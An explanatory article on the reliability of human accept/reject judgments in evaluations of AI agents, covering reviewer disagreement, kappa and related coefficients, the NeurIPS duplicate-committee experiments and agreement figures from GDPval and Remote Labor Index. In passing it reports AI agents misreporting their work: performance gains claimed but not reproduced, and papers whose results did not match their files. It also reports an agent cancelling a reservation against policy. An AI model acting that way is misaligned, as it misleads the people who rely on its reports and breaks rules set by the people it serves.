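# How Reliable Are Human Acceptance Judgments in Evaluations of AI Agents?

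## What an acceptance judgment is, and what it would mean for it to be true

An acceptance judgment is a qualified person's yes or no on whether a piece of work is good enough for a stated use. Researchers who evaluate AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools) collect these judgments on code changes, research papers and commissioned work. They report the share of yeses, called the acceptance rate, as a measure of what the agents can do. How useful that measure is depends on what a yes is supposed to establish, which can be unclear even for a change of a few lines of code.

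*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in jsonschema, an open-source C++ program. The task was to write a helper function called LOG_WARNING and route every warning through it, so that each warning begins with the same prefix and goes to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems. When a warning ran over several lines, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest to standard error directly. Users see the same text as they would if the whole warning went through the helper, and Lu and colleagues call the two versions "behaviorally the same". Both versions pass a test that compares the printed output with the expected output. But the task's criteria required the proper multi-line form before the change could be merged, or taken into the shared codebase, because if somebody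 later changes the helper to write to a log file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

That is one maintainer's standard (maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a codebase). Another maintainer might merge the patch, because the program prints what it should and nobody has proposed moving the warnings. Reviewers do disagree in this way. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities, and found opposing scores on 15 to 37% of the patch revisions they studied. On one Qt patch, the first reviewer approved with +2 and another blocked with −2, wanting a wider scope. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the patch's author abandoned it.

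### How an accept/reject evaluation runs

An organiser gives an agent a task, and the agent hands in an output such as a patch, a manuscript or a report for a client. A rater who knows the field examines the output, ideally without knowing who or what produced it, and accepts or rejects it, sometimes with a reason. The organiser repeats this over many tasks and calculates the share of judged outputs that were accepted. The question given to raters includes the output's intended use. A maintainer who would not merge a patch today might still call it a useful start, so asking whether it should be merged and asking whether it is a useful start yield different rates for the same work.

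Some evaluations have people set the acceptance criteria in advance instead of rating each solution. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours per task writing down what they would demand of a solution. They sorted these demands into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser marks of quality. Tests, scripts and an AI model then apply the criteria, and a patch passes if it clears every blocker. The result still depends on human judgment, because the developers decided which demands were blockers. If the maintainer of jsonschema had classed the multi-line form as a lesser mark of quality, that shortcut alone would not have failed the patch.

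Collecting these judgments costs far more than running a test suite, so the main reason to use raters is to catch what tests miss. A test suite can pass wrong code because it leaves some situations unchecked, and it can fail correct code because it requires a particular function name or error message. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the second fault arises because developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change awaiting a maintainer's decision) to check that one change, not every other correct solution. Conventional tests also hardly measure whether a patch keeps to its task, follows the project's conventions and remains readable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the benchmark's aim as finding out whether a patch is good enough to merge, beyond passing tests. Outside programming, there are often no tests to run. A company whose AI agent answers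 customers has no answer key for yesterday's conversations, so someone has to read and judge them.

### Three things "ground truth" can mean

"Ground truth" means the labels that an evaluation treats as correct when it scores a system. The term has three meanings, and in practice a label can fit one without fitting the others.

An acceptance judgment can be true in the sense that it matches a fact that doesn't depend on what any rater thinks, such as whether a program runs faster after a change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 fixes that coding agents wrote to speed up software. In one, the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the fix 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes and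 found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 improved less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Among the 23 rejected fixes they could run, the claimed gain held for 6. They chose and tested the two groups differently, and gave the rejected fixes only a three-run trial on workloads that AI agents had mostly built, so the results don't measure how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad. They do show that whether a fix is merged is a separate question from whether it speeds up the software.

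Ground truth can also mean the consensus of qualified raters. This is the natural choice when no instrument exists to measure something, such as the neutrality of a news summary. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure used by their company, Forum AI. Domain experts label each item under a written standard, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Disputes that remain because reasonable experts differ at a deep level, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", go to a larger group and then, if that group can't agree either, to a majority vote. The procedure always produces a label, but the label alone doesn't show how close the vote was. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much disagreement final labels can hide. Two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 customer-service conversations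 and disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the conversations. After a meeting to settle the differences, the reference labels contained no undecided items.

The third candidate is the decision that counts in practice, such as a project merging a change, a conference accepting a paper or a client paying for work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this standard for 567 pull requests that developers had produced with the coding tool Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were accepted as submitted. Either 83.8% or 46% can be called the acceptance rate, depending on whether pull requests that were revised before merging count as accepted.

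Real decisions are valuable evidence because someone had to live with them, but they also depend on much besides the work. In the data of Qi and colleagues, acceptance rose from between 31 and 37% to 70% with the agent's track record in the repository, while they detected no comparable difference in the tests or measurements that came with the fix. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied the files that configure servers and cloud services. Within the same repositories, maintainers merged pull requests with disclosed agent authorship less often for nearly every type of change, but showed no such pattern where the agent's part was undisclosed. Closer scrutiny of visible agents could explain this, as could laxer supervision by the developers who run them. The same study warns that a closed pull request was not necessarily rejected. Merged work may also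 need later fixes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of drawing verified follow-up fixes were 1.62 times those of human merges in the same repositories.

One maintainer favours the LOG_WARNING patch and one opposes it. Whether their disagreement is noise depends on the question they are judging. If the question is what the program prints, there is no noise, since both would give the same answer. If it is whether the shortcut will cause a fault within a year, one of them is mistaken. Correcting that mistake requires evidence about the program and its future, and polling ten more maintainers with the same hunch would add little.

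If consensus defines the correct label, two maintainers can disagree about a patch without either being wrong about any fact. Suppose 70% of qualified maintainers would send the patch back. The correct label is then "reject". A randomly chosen maintainer gives that label 70% of the time, and the majority of three chosen independently gives it 78% of the time. The noise comes from which raters happen to be chosen, and adding raters reduces it. But if the profession is evenly divided, there is no majority label to find, and adding raters only makes the even split clearer.

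If the actual decision is the standard, whoever merges or closes the pull request settles its label, and the other maintainer's view doesn't change it. The label is still noisy, because the decision can depend on circumstances such as who was on duty or whether a release was near. Hirao and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among abandoned patches, those with strongly opposed scores more often had problems outside the patch itself, mainly release planning and other people working on the same problem at the same time.

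### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated judgments of the same work agree. Validity is the extent to which a judgment measures what people say it measures. An organiser can estimate reliability without deciding what makes a judgment true, by collecting two verdicts on each item and comparing them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this when it sent a share of its submissions to two separate committees. To define validity, however, someone must first choose whether a true judgment is one that matches a fact, a consensus or a decision.

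A judgment can be reliable without being valid. Im ran agents through 2,160 simulated conversations with customers of an airline and a shop, and had an AI model judge each transcript twice in place of a human rater. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. That scoring checks the final state of the database and the required actions against an answer key. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this sort in their sample of 120, and the judge passed all 11. The judge was a small, older model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger one, still passed 6 of them when it judged without the policy document.

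A rater can also fail in the opposite way, by answering the right question inconsistently. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches to their own projects much as they do in ordinary work, but accepted only about 68% of 47 human-written patches that those projects had already merged. Collecting more verdicts per patch would help with this inconsistency, but not with the problem with Im's judge.

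### Agreement rate, kappa and the trouble with rare acceptances

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It has an obvious weakness. Two raters who reject nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they have read the work. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, the coefficient kappa:

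kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. Chance agreement is the share of items on which two raters would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts independently of each other and of the work. It equals the product of their acceptance rates, which is the share both would accept, plus the product of their rejection rates, which is the share both would reject.

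Suppose two raters judge 100 items from an agent that seldom does acceptable work. Both reject 95, both accept 1, and they split on 4, two in each direction. They agree on 96% of items, and each accepts 3 and rejects 97. Chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.942, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. If the agent were better and each rater accepted about half the items, the same four splits would give a kappa of about 0.92.

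| | Acceptances rare | Acceptances near half |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1 | 48 |
| Both reject | 95 | 48 |
| Raters split | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 94.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In the first column, each rater accepted three items and would report an acceptance rate of 3%, but they had only one accepted item in common. A reader who saw only the two rates might well suppose that the raters had accepted the same three items.

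*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a similar case with real data from veterinary medicine. Examiners gave a yes or no for breeding on 60 eyes and agreed on 53, or 88%. Kappa was 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were yeses. If the 53 agreements had been split into 27 yeses and 26 noes, kappa would have been 0.77. A skew toward one answer can also hide an improvement in agreement. Im's two annotators judged whether an agent had kept to company policy and at first agreed on 65.0% of the conversations. After they met to align their criteria, they agreed on 74.2%, yet kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both had begun to answer "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 0.49 to about 0.63 and offset the gain.

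When there are several raters or some ratings are missing, the usual choice is alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On the rare-acceptance items, alpha is 0.32, close to kappa.

Kappa and alpha are the most widely used reliability coefficients, but *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) records a growing number of complaints about them since 2013. The main complaint is that they penalize raters for the make-up of the sample. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that when nearly all the work is bad, kappa gives two experts no credit for correctly rejecting nearly all of it. It also argues that kappa's correction for chance unrealistically assumes that raters always guess.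 Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* illustrates. If the one joint acceptance in the first column became a joint rejection, kappa would drop to −0.02 while agreement stayed at 96%.

Critics often prefer Kilem Gwet's coefficient, AC1. It keeps the form of Cohen's equation but replaces chance agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two acceptance rates. This term is small when acceptances are rare, so AC1 for the first column is 0.96. Vach and Gerke argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the two coefficients compare observed agreement with conceptually different quantities and respond completely differently to the balance of verdicts, so one cannot replace the other.

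Adding a third rater who rejects all 100 items unread shows the difference. This rater agrees with each of the others on 97 items, while those two agree with each other on 96. For either new pairing, AC1 is 0.97 and kappa is 0, which is the right value if the aim is to measure whether raters can recognise acceptable work. The critics are still partly right, because a kappa of 0.31 does not show that the first two raters are incompetent. Their 95 joint rejections may all be correct. They accepted only five items between them, and agreed on only one of those. Testing whether they can recognise acceptable work would require a sample that contains more of it.

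## What happens when peer review is run twice

NeurIPS has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two committees that judged them separately. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Comparing their decisions shows how often two groups of experts accept the same papers.

### How the conference duplicated its papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They drew 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. They formed the committees by splitting the reviewers at random and the area chairs (who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision) by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each of the 170 papers got at least three reviewers from each committee. Authors replied to both sets of reviews, and the conference took any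 paper that either committee accepted. Reviewers did not know which papers were being reviewed twice, but area chairs did.

After four papers dropped out, the committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%. Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%, so the rate was not very surprising. People in the field reacted more strongly to how little the accepted lists overlapped. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

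Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which received 9,122 submissions. They assigned each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between the two copies. No senior area chair handled both copies, and this time nobody on the committees knew about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, compared with 35.1% expected by chance.

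Those 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. A withdrawal removes both copies, so the published figure counts each withdrawn paper as an agreement. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them, which raises the disagreement rate to 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

| | 2014 | 2021, as published | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
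| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 | 203 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 | 462 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 18.0% |
| Kappa | 0.330 | 0.345 | 0.314 |

In both years, a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted list. The estimated chance that a rejected paper would get in on a rerun fell from 17.5% to 14.9%, but only because the 2021 figure includes withdrawn papers. Without them it is 18.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues had reason to include them, because authors mostly withdraw papers that are heading for rejection, and many of the 118 would probably have been rejected twice. The fairest figure for 2021 lies somewhere between the two columns, and neither column shows a clear change in the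 consistency of the process over seven years.

The figure of one half is imprecise. Because the 2014 sample had so few accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would survive a rerun between 38 and 64%. Huang's interval for 2021 is 43 to 55%. Some authors in 2021 also put more effort into persuading the committee that already liked their paper. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee with the higher scores, but the conference accepted just two of those papers, so these one-sided replies can explain few of the 203 split decisions.

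The organisers summed up each experiment as a "relative improvement" over random decisions, 31% in 2014 and 35% in 2021. This is kappa, the chance-corrected agreement defined earlier, under another name. Relative improvement is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. Since disagreement is 1 minus agreement,

1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

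For 2021 this gives 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 34.5%. The published figure for 2014 is 31%, but it was calculated with a rounded acceptance rate of 25%, and the exact rates give 33%.

### How much of a score belongs to the paper

Cortes and Lawrence trace the disagreement to the reviewers' scores, which ran from 1 to 10. Their model divides the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

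score = f_i + b_j + e_ij

The term f_i is what all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e_ij is the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. Fitting the model to around 6,000 scores gives variances of 1.28 for f_i, 0.24 for b_j and 1.27 for e_ij. Programme chairs can estimate a reviewer's generosity from the scores that person gives other papers, and subtract it. The shared part then accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the remaining variance. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, though it would also include any prejudice common to all the reviewers.

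The estimate of half may be too high. If two single scores correlate at 0.50, the averages of three scores should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The average scores of the two real committees correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also predicts more agreement than the real committees showed. With three reviewers per paper, about 63% of the simulated accepted list stays the same on a rerun, compared with half for the real committees. Cortes and Lawrence point out that sampling error could explain the gap in the lists. It less easily explains the gap in the correlations, which is about three standard errors. Discussion among reviewers could be part of the reason. Reviewers on one committee read each other's reviews and adjust their scores, and a model fitted to those scores counts the resulting agreement as a property of the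 paper. Huang suspects this bias in a similar model of another conference.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the scores predicted a paper's later influence. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Part of the difference arises because the accepted papers had all scored well, and such a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge.

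### What the area chairs thought had happened

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers took the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, and asked what had gone wrong. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee had been right.

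In the comments, one chair wrote of "noise on the decision frontier", where one committee happened to feel a little more generous. Other chairs described experts who disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Only in these cases can one say that a committee got a fact wrong. Otherwise the verdict depended on who was asked, and more time spent reviewing the paper might not have changed it.

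The area chairs' markings partly support the borderline explanation. When entering a recommendation, they could note that a paper might move up or down. If we count a weak acceptance and a rejection as agreement, and do the same for a near-miss rejection and an ordinary acceptance, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. In the remaining disagreements, neither committee had marked its decision as close. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. An evaluation that treats a unanimous panel as proof of a correct label would have given these papers opposite labels depending on which committee it used.

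### Why a stricter bar makes outcomes more arbitrary

NeurIPS selects the accepted papers it judges best for talks, called orals and spotlights, and the rest appear as posters. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these grades, along with the area chairs' notes, to work out what would have happened at other acceptance rates.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would turn down | Improvement over chance |
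|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Actual acceptances, minus posters marked as movable down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual acceptances, plus rejections marked as movable up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

At the strictest setting, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. They would have disagreed on 48 of 882 papers, but the number is that low only because both would have rejected nearly everything.

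A paper's average score depends partly on reviewers' shared opinion of it and partly on which reviewers it happened to get. Outstanding papers are rare, so the higher the acceptance bar, the more papers there are just below it for each one clearly above. A few of the papers just below the bar get in because they draw enthusiastic reviewers, and a second set of reviewers would let in a different few.

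A simple calculation shows how much a lower acceptance rate alone increases disagreement about accepted papers. Suppose that two committees' average scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.586, as the final scores did in 2021. If each committee accepts 22.7% of papers, the other would reject about half of them, close to the actual share. With the same correlation and 3.1% accepted, the share rises to about three-quarters. The actual share for orals and spotlights was even higher. The organisers suggest that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective, because chairs also consider how many people will be interested.

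Lowering the bar to raise the acceptance rate from 22.7% to 34.4% left the improvement over chance at 35%. An agent that seldom does acceptable work is, in effect, submitting to a very selective conference, and its few acceptances are the judgments a new rater is most likely to reverse.

### What later studies add

No machine-learning conference appears to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021. Two studies from autumn 2026 instead use public review scores from ICLR, another large conference in the field, to estimate what would happen if peer review were rerun.

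Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fit a model to the scores reviewers gave before any discussion and simulate a conference that accepts the top 32% of submissions. A second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023, and would accept 47% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in November 2026. Random selection would match 32%, so kappa falls from about 0.36 to 0.22.

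Between 2023 and 2025, the decline occurred because papers' scores moved closer together. Carelessness does not explain it, since reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before. "Clear accept" scores fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all scores, and by 2025 six scores in ten were one of the two marginal grades on either side of the threshold. For 2027, ICLR also cut its scale from six levels to four, and papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four. With these changes, 21% of papers in the simulation tie exactly at the cutoff. The changes did more damage to the accepted list that year than the growth in noise did.

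Huang uses the final scores, after discussion, and finds no robust trend in instability from 2017 to 2025. The two results are compatible, since Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend when they use final scores. Huang's simulated committees disagree on 23 to 30% of papers, depending on the year, when each paper has two reviewers, and on 18 to 24% when each has four. These are probably underestimates. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement for committees of four, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

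Discussion makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. At ICLR 2025, among papers that stayed in the process, two scores for the same paper correlated at 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 after it. At NeurIPS 2021, where two separate committees scored the same papers, the correlation between the committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Reviewers came to agree more with others in their own discussion, but hardly more with anyone outside it. A 2012 study of grant review by Fogelholm and colleagues, cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, also found that panel discussion did not improve reliability for medical research proposals. An organiser who wants to measure how far raters agree therefore has to collect their verdicts before they talk.

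Grant review also shows how the choice of sample can affect measured agreement. Pier and colleagues reported in 2018 that reviewers of the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health agreed little. Erosheva and colleagues later cautioned that such a result does not prove that reviewers cannot judge. If the applications are all of similar standard, reviewers have few differences in quality to agree about, and the agreement coefficient falls towards zero. Statisticians call this range restriction, and Arbuzov and colleagues observed it at ICLR when clear acceptances became less common.

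Agreement between reviews can look worse outside these fields. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older test in which researchers resubmitted published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them. Nine went through review unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. Nine papers are too few to estimate a rejection rate, but the referees evidently found grounds to reject work that earlier referees had passed.

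Both NeurIPS experiments also predate the widespread use of AI in reviewing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference ICML rejected 497 papers connected to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI use. *APRES* (2026) used the same two-committee design with AI reviewers and found them considerably more consistent than the human committees of 2014 and 2021. If human reviewers rely on the same few models, their verdicts may also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

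### From two committees to one rater

Some differences between agent evaluations and conferences increase the noise and others reduce it, so the figure of 23 or 26% shouldn't be applied to agent evaluations unchanged.

The most obvious difference is that many agent evaluations use a single rater per item. Huang calculates that the correlation of 0.586 between the 2021 committees implies a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.32 between two individual reviewers. Under the same normal model, with 22.7% of work accepted, a second reviewer would reject about 65% of the items that the first accepted, compared with 51% for committees.

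Judging work against a fixed bar also adds noise from differences in raters' generosity, which a conference largely removes. NeurIPS corrects scores for each reviewer's generosity, its senior chairs calibrate decisions against each other, and the number of places is limited. This procedure helps to hold the total steady, so the two committees' similar totals (43 and 44 papers in 2014, 206 and 195 in 2021) do not show that an acceptance rate stays stable when the accepted items change. In an agent evaluation without a quota, a more generous rater accepts more. Under the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated, if an average reviewer would accept 23% of a large set of work, a reviewer one standard deviation more generous would accept about 33%, and one harsher by the same amount about 15%. When one person rates everything, this error directly biases the agent's reported capability, and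 adding tasks does not reduce it.

Other differences favour agent evaluations. Conference reviewers must judge novelty and importance, whereas a maintainer may only have to decide whether a patch fixes a bug in a form the project can accept. If the bar is fixed, accepting one patch also doesn't require rejecting another. Agents' work may also vary more in quality than papers near a conference's cutoff, since some patches fail to run and others are plainly fine. The same raters are more consistent when quality varies more. If the shared variance in Cortes and Lawrence's model doubled while reviewers' individual opinions varied as before, the correlation between two calibrated scores would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. For the same reason, raters may appear to get worse as evaluators remove easy items.

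### AI-written papers in blind review

Peer review is a test of AI agents when the agents write the papers. For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said the highest-scoring paper would very likely have been accepted, but the team withdrew it as planned.

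The system wrote the papers without human edits, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the three were not a random sample of its work. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of three papers has a 70% chance, at least one gets in 97% of the time, and one or none gets in 22% of the time. One acceptance in three is therefore about what ordinary or somewhat weaker workshop submissions would achieve. The team similarly judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Readers can weigh the result only because the team reported all three submissions and said it had tried no other venue.

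Soon afterwards, the company Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into its main proceedings. The announcement is reproduced in *zochi publishes a paper*. ACL (2025) records more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, a rate of about 20%. For a single submission, acceptance there is much stronger evidence than acceptance at the workshop. But a developer who submitted ten papers of average standard for the venue would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, so the number of submissions matters as much as the conference's selectivity.

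In the NeurIPS experiments, a second committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the first had rejected. If each resubmission has that chance of acceptance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one acceptance is 39% in three resubmissions (1 − 0.85³) and 80% in ten. Someone who hears only about the acceptance cannot tell how many tries it took.

This overstates the prospects of hopeless papers and understates those of borderline ones, because 15% is an average over all rejected papers. Suppose that 30% of rejected papers are borderline, with a 50% chance of acceptance at each submission, and that the rest have no chance, which still gives an average of 15%. After three submissions, 88% of the borderline papers will have been accepted and none of the others, or 26% of all rejected papers.

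Resubmission is already common among human authors. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, cite a study that traces much of a conference's reviewing load to resubmitted borderline papers. Some authors submit a paper again before they receive the first decision. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference threw out 141 papers for breaking its rule on multiple submissions, and that its organisers believe the true number of violations was much higher.

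AI systems make extra attempts cheap. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents produce 117 papers at about $9 each. None reached the standard of a top venue. In 77% of the papers by one agent, Kimi Code, the results did not match the underlying files, compared with 5% for Codex. The reviewers in this study were also AI agents, and they gave lower scores when they could inspect the code and logs alongside the manuscript. A conference reviewer who reads only the manuscript would struggle to notice such a mismatch, and a developer with a hundred papers could submit the most convincing ones.

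In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) present a system that beat the best human results on 86 of 107 research problems and wrote a paper about each of the 86. Their audit reproduced the reported scores and found no invented references among 1,814. Automated reviewers gave the papers higher average ratings than accepted ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Zhang and colleagues had tested one of these reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on 200 human papers from ICLR 2025. It rated accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers rated them 1.52 points higher. The average of 5.7 it gave ScientistTwo's papers is therefore weak evidence of what a human committee would decide. The reproduced results are better evidence of the work's quality.

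## How often experts disagree about agents' work

Three recent evaluations had experts judge AI work outside peer review and published how often the experts agreed. They agreed 71% of the time on professional tasks, 94% on freelance projects, and, depending on which judgments count, 53% to 77% on research proposals. The freelance raters rejected nearly everything, which alone produces high agreement, so the 94% rate does not necessarily mean that freelance work is the easiest to judge.

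### A model's work beside a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested seven AI models on 220 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own work. A grader from the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told which came from a professional and which from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

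To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their scores. Two graders with the same verdict get 1, two with opposite preferences get 0, and a tie against a preference gets 0.5. Averaging over pairs of graders and then over deliverables gives 70.8%.

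This measure gives a higher figure than the share of graders who gave the same verdict. A grader who called everything a tie would score at least 50% agreement with any other grader. So would two graders who answered at random, if both gave each verdict with the same probability. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.42. It is probably lower, because the weaker models lost most of their comparisons. GPT-4o won 12.5%, and if there were no ties, two graders would agree on 78% of its deliverables by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's. The same pattern would appear if graders agreed more often by chance because most verdicts went against those models. The paper gives no chance-corrected figure, on the grounds that kappa and similar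 coefficients suit ordered scores less well, although versions for ordered scores exist.

A preference also differs from an acceptance judgment. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of ratings, called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and called it usable but weaker than the professional's in the remaining 48% or so. A client might therefore have paid for GPT-5's work on many of the tasks it lost.

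### Whether a client would accept it

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures acceptance directly. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, such as architectural plans, animations and product designs. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. Raters compared the agent's deliverable with the professional's, knowing which was which. They accepted the agent's if it met the brief as well as the professional's did and a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional's version had minor flaws, raters excused similar ones in the agent's. Three raters judged independently, and the majority decided. Raters spent 11.4 minutes on average and were told to stop as soon as they found a critical flaw.

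The six agents in the original test had between 0.8 and 2.5% of their projects accepted. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% that month, a difference of less than one project in 240.)

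Mazeika and colleagues put the raters' agreement in the original test at 94.4% and call this high reliability. But two raters who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95.1%. This comparison is slightly unfair, because individual raters must have accepted more than the majority did. If 94.4% is the share of rater pairs that gave the same verdict, raters split on 8.4% of deliverables, since two of the three pairs disagree in every split. The majority accepted only 1.75% of deliverables, averaged over the six agents. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.36 if all those acceptances were unanimous and about 0.14 if all were two-to-one votes.

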